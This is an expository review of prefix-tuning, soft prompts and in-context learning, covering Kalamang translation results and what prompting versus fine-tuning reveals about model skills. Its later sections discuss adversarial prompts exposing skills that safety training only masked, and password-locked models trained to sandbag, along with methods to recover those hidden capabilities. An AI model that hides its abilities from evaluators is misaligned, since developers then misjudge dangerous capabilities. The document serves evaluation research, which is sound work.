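Soft prompts can sometimes work without pretrained skills. On the two-coin mixture, they brought an untrained transformer surprisingly close to optimal predictions, although the predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Wang and Lin (2025), cited by Hsu and Lai, found that soft prompts can make randomly initialized transformers memorize finite datasets. So the failure on Spanish vocabulary isn't because prompts are generally unable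 to make a transformer memorize.

### Moving the prefix out of the softmax

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues dispute that fixed attention explains the poor results of prefix-tuning on large models. They plotted the final-layer attention of LLaMA2-7B-Chat with and without a trained prefix, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. The prefix considerably changed the pattern of attention over the content, though the plots cover only one example from each of two datasets. This change is compatible with the one-layer result, which doesn't hold in deeper layers.

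They blame the competition for attention between prefix and input instead. Their method removes it by adding a separate term to the original output t_i:

new output = t_i + φ(q_i) M

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function of the query and M is a learned matrix. Wang and colleagues trained on one example per class, which meant between 6 and 28 examples, and averaged test accuracy over five trials:

| Model and task | PrefixMemory-Tuning | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
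| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, emotions | 45.2% | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Wikipedia topics | 92.7% | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B, dates | 71.2% | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, emotions | 37.3% | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Wikipedia topics | 96.9% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dates | 76.6% | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% |

On average, the new method beat prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1. Its added term does not directly change the attention weights in any layer, so editing attention directly was not necessary for these tasks.

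The method moves the prefix out of the softmax and also replaces a short list of vectors with a more flexible matrix, so the results don't prove that competition for attention was the problem. Wang and colleagues connect the switch to a matrix to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), which they say sets an upper bound on how much new information a prompt can supply. They acknowledge that they haven't thoroughly tested the parts of their design separately.

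Poor training may also have lowered the prefix scores. LLaMA2's score of 5.6% on emotions is barely above the 3.6% expected from guessing among 28 labels. Wang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.00002, far below the 0.005 that Genewein and colleagues used to tune their much smaller models.

With so few training examples, test accuracy depends on how well each method generalizes as well as on its expressiveness, so it can't be used to rank the methods by expressiveness alone. Full fine-tuning can represent anything that LoRA can, yet it scored almost 29 points lower on the date task with LLaMA2.

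## Eliciting and adding capabilities in large language models

Petrov and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits they found apply to large pretrained models. They still draw four conclusions about such models, with varying caution:

- Context-based methods "won't lose pretrained skills", while full fine-tuning can make a model forget them.
- In-context learning "will likely fail" at translating into a language the model has never seen, even if the prompt contains many translated sentences.
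- Prompts "might be unable" to steer a model towards new harmful behavior. When adversarial prompts get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, this therefore indicates that the training masked unwanted skills without removing them.
- If prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model "likely lacks" one of the key skills for it.

### Keeping and losing skills

A prompt cannot permanently erase a skill, because the weights stay the same and the original behavior returns once the user removes the prompt. This is true of any method that freezes the weights, whatever it does to attention. However, a prompt can make other skills unavailable while it is in place, as happened with the prefixes that selected one of the digit tasks.

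Fine-tuning can do lasting damage, but this depends on the kind of training. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to translate rare languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They trained one version to reproduce reference translations and another by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for more overlap with the reference. They then tested both on languages from unrelated families, with the same kind of help in the prompt. On Kachin, the original model scored 18 out of 100 for overlap with the reference, the version trained to reproduce references scored 1, and the reinforcement learning version scored 27. Training the model to reproduce references seems to have damaged its ability to use a dictionary for an unfamiliar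 language, while reinforcement learning seems to have improved it.

### Translating an unseen language

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a Kalamang benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, 375 sentences with their English translations. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Tanzer provided a human comparison by reading the grammar for more than ten hours and then translating the test sentences over several weeks, with access to the other materials and the internet.

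In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report scores for translation into Kalamang using chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Tanzer, a human beginner, scored 57.0, and the best model in the original study scored 45.8. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole grammar at once, scored 59.1. However, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that Gemini failed to match the human. Either way, a gap of two points means little on a test of 50 short sentences with only one human for comparison. Gemini was about as good as that beginner, who was far from fluent.

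To find out which part of the book helped, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and scored the translations with chrF++, a variant that also takes word order into account:

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
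| --- | --- | --- |
| No part of the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, although they make up less than a fifth of the book. The whole book scored slightly higher than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the test words appeared in the prompt. A much shorter prompt, with five relevant example sentences for each word, scored 38.9, higher than the whole book. Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 on the chrF scale without help, 56.7 with sentence pairs, and 58.2 with sentence pairs and grammar together.

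The prediction that in-context learning would fail even with many translated sentences was too pessimistic, since such sentences helped most. This doesn't contradict the result about attention. A large model has learned to find a matching word in its context and copy what stands next to it, and it can apply this procedure to an unseen language. The one-layer formula allows this because each input word can attend to a different entry in the prompt and so receive a different added vector. Petrov and colleagues expected context to work well for models with "transferable skills", such as basic algorithms, but they mistakenly treated translation as a task that such skills can't help with.

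Petty and colleagues tested whether models can also follow grammatical rules without example sentences. They invented pairs of languages, gave GPT-5 the rules and vocabulary to translate between them, and counted only exact matches as correct. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the size of a human language's, with several thousand rules. The target language's word order made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of human languages. The most common errors were wrong words, invented words and words left untranslated. Finding the right entry in a long prompt therefore seems to be harder for these models than rearranging a sentence.

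Context also helps more where a model knows less. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested translation from constructed languages such as Klingon and Esperanto. Adding vocabulary to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by 9.8 points for languages with words invented from scratch, and by 5.1 points for those with words adapted from natural languages. If prompts could only bring out stored knowledge, one would expect the larger gain in the second group.

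Fine-tuning also works, but it isn't always better than prompting. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to teach Qwen all eight constructed languages for which they had enough sentence pairs. But when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on about 1,200 pairs from the Kalamang book, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than it did with the same pairs in its prompt.

A model's ability to learn from context is itself stored in its weights, and training can improve it. Šnajdr and colleagues kept Kalamang out of their training data, but reinforcement learning on other languages still raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. The score was 8.4 points lower when they trained and tested without dictionary entries, 7.3 points lower without example sentences, and only 1.5 points lower without the grammar.

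### Overriding learned habits

A prompt may supply new information more easily than it overrides existing behavior. Petrov and colleagues write that their theory explains the observation in Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, that examples in a prompt cannot overcome what a model learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA and Falcon models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative". The models learned to predict the reversed labels better than chance but stayed less confident than with normal labels. Their confidence leveled off before the context was full, and telling them about the reversal helped only at first.

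The same paper also has evidence that models can learn something new from context. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. No model could have seen these messages in pretraining, yet nearly all of them did better than chance after reading labeled examples. The models also learned arbitrary labels, such as A for positive and B for negative, faster than reversed labels.

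A fixed pattern of attention doesn't explain this difference, since it would restrict the model whatever the labels were. The Bayesian account of Genewein and colleagues fits better, because a strong prior against reversed labels takes more evidence to overcome. But an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior includes the reversed rule would keep improving, so this account doesn't explain why confidence leveled off. One possible reason is that the models gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, so early examples may have added little.

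In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues studied in-context learning with far more examples than usual, and in one test they reversed the labels of financial news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeats this test and finds that a model adopts the reversed labels, but needs many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot reverse the meaning of labels, and cites earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually could. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that even models with little more than a billion parameters learn reversed labels on some kinds of task. How much a model resists reversed labels therefore depends on the model, the task and the number of examples.

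A long prompt can improve a model's performance without teaching it a new rule. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a list of problems without solutions can produce substantial gains, according to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024). Such a prompt contains no answers to learn from, so it probably helps the model recognize a kind of task it can already do.

### What adversarial prompts reveal

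The argument that adversarial prompts expose hidden skills assumes that a prompt cannot add a skill. The Kalamang results weaken this assumption because they show that a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. An adversarial prompt therefore reveals a hidden skill only if it doesn't contain what the answer requires.

Many prompts are too short to contain the knowledge in the answers they elicit. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold at most 300 bits, about as much as 37 characters of plain text. If a prompt of that length leads to a long and accurate technical answer, nearly all of the answer's substance must come from the weights. This argument supports the conclusion that alignment training masks skills, and it doesn't depend on how attention works. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing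 body of work in which safety training and attempts to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge often hid that knowledge without removing it.

There is less support for the more reassuring suggestion that prompts might be unable to produce new harmful behavior. A user who supplies the missing facts may be able to rely on the model's general skills for the rest. Instructions in a prompt are also a weak safeguard. Kossen and colleagues warn that later user input could easily override them, because models give more weight to the most recent text.

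### What a failed prompt shows

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) was an early attempt to use prefixes to test what a model has learned. With this method, the prefix might learn the task itself, and a good score would then not be evidence of what the model had learned. As a control, the study also trained prefixes for a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. These did barely better than always guessing the most common label, so the much better results with the pretrained GPT-2 came mostly from what the model had learned.

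A failed prefix is harder to interpret, because the training may have caused the failure. Researchers can check for this using models with a known hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

In these models, some prompt certainly brings out the skill, since the password does. But such a prompt is hard to find, because a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^45 prompts of ten tokens. A model can also be deliberately trained so that ordinary prompting methods fail. For multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues included a worked example with the correct answer in every prompt, and trained the model to answer badly anyway unless it saw the password. A tester who relied on such prompts would wrongly conclude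 that the model lacked the knowledge.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each had its own password.

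Fine-tuning can also fail to recover a skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, they recovered most of the programming skill but had much less success with mathematics, because the locked model solved too few problems for the reward to work. Small models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it later.

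Greenblatt and colleagues didn't design their password-locked models to resist clever prompting, so their results don't show how much worse prompting is than fine-tuning. Password locks like theirs resist prompting only weakly, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Researchers have since built stronger locks that also change the model's internal representations when the password is absent. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), changing only the context, without training or demonstrations, recovered part of the hidden skill. *Reference-Grafting* describes a third approach, which edits the model's internal activations while it runs. On multiple-choice reasoning, this recovers about as much as fine-tuning does.

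A failed prompt or prefix is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing. The evidence is stronger if the same search, on the same model, reliably finds skills of similar difficulty that the model is known to have. Petrov and colleagues also argue, with better support, that attention patterns alone cannot explain a model's behavior, since a prefix can switch tasks without changing relative attention.

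### Written reasoning and tools

The result about attention covers only passes over the same content, and each token a model writes adds new content for the next pass. Suppose a model can sort digits only in ascending order. To get descending order, a prompt could ask it to write the ascending list and then copy that list backwards. If the model can copy backwards, it gives the right answer without having to attend first to the largest digits in the original input. The limit on relative attention still applies to each pass, but it doesn't restrict what the model writes for later passes to use.

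*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The transformer needs to generate text to do this, because some computations take arbitrarily many steps and one pass performs only a limited number. The theorem is compatible with the counting limit on text prompts, since covering more functions requires longer prompts. Like the universality theorems, it concerns specially chosen weights.

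Tools can give a model information that is in neither its weights nor its prompt, such as a search result or the output of a program. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model doesn't measure what it could do with tools, or inside software that runs it as an agent. A test that allows only one immediate answer may also miss capabilities that depend on tools or agent software.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

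Developers who test a model for dangerous capabilities have to decide whether prompting is enough. Greenblatt and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned in 2023 and 2024 to use fine-tuning as well. For its 2024 tests of Claude 3, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this approach by training locked models on answers from a weaker model. The locked models outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below their hidden ability.

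The right test depends partly on what access people will have. If a developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, the tests should include fine-tuning, because users can fine-tune it too. If users can only write prompts, fine-tuning is still a useful check, since millions of users will try far more prompts than any team of testers.

One theoretical reason to prefer fine-tuning is that it can change how queries and keys interact, which no prompt can do. The experiments with hidden skills give a stronger reason, and they don't rely on the theory. A developer also can't use the theory to work out how many demonstrations are enough, or whether a high score after fine-tuning reflects a hidden skill or a new one. The developer can investigate the second question by training a weaker model on the same data. If a few demonstrations greatly improve the stronger model, even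 on problems unlike those in the training data, but barely help the weaker one, the stronger model probably had the skill already.
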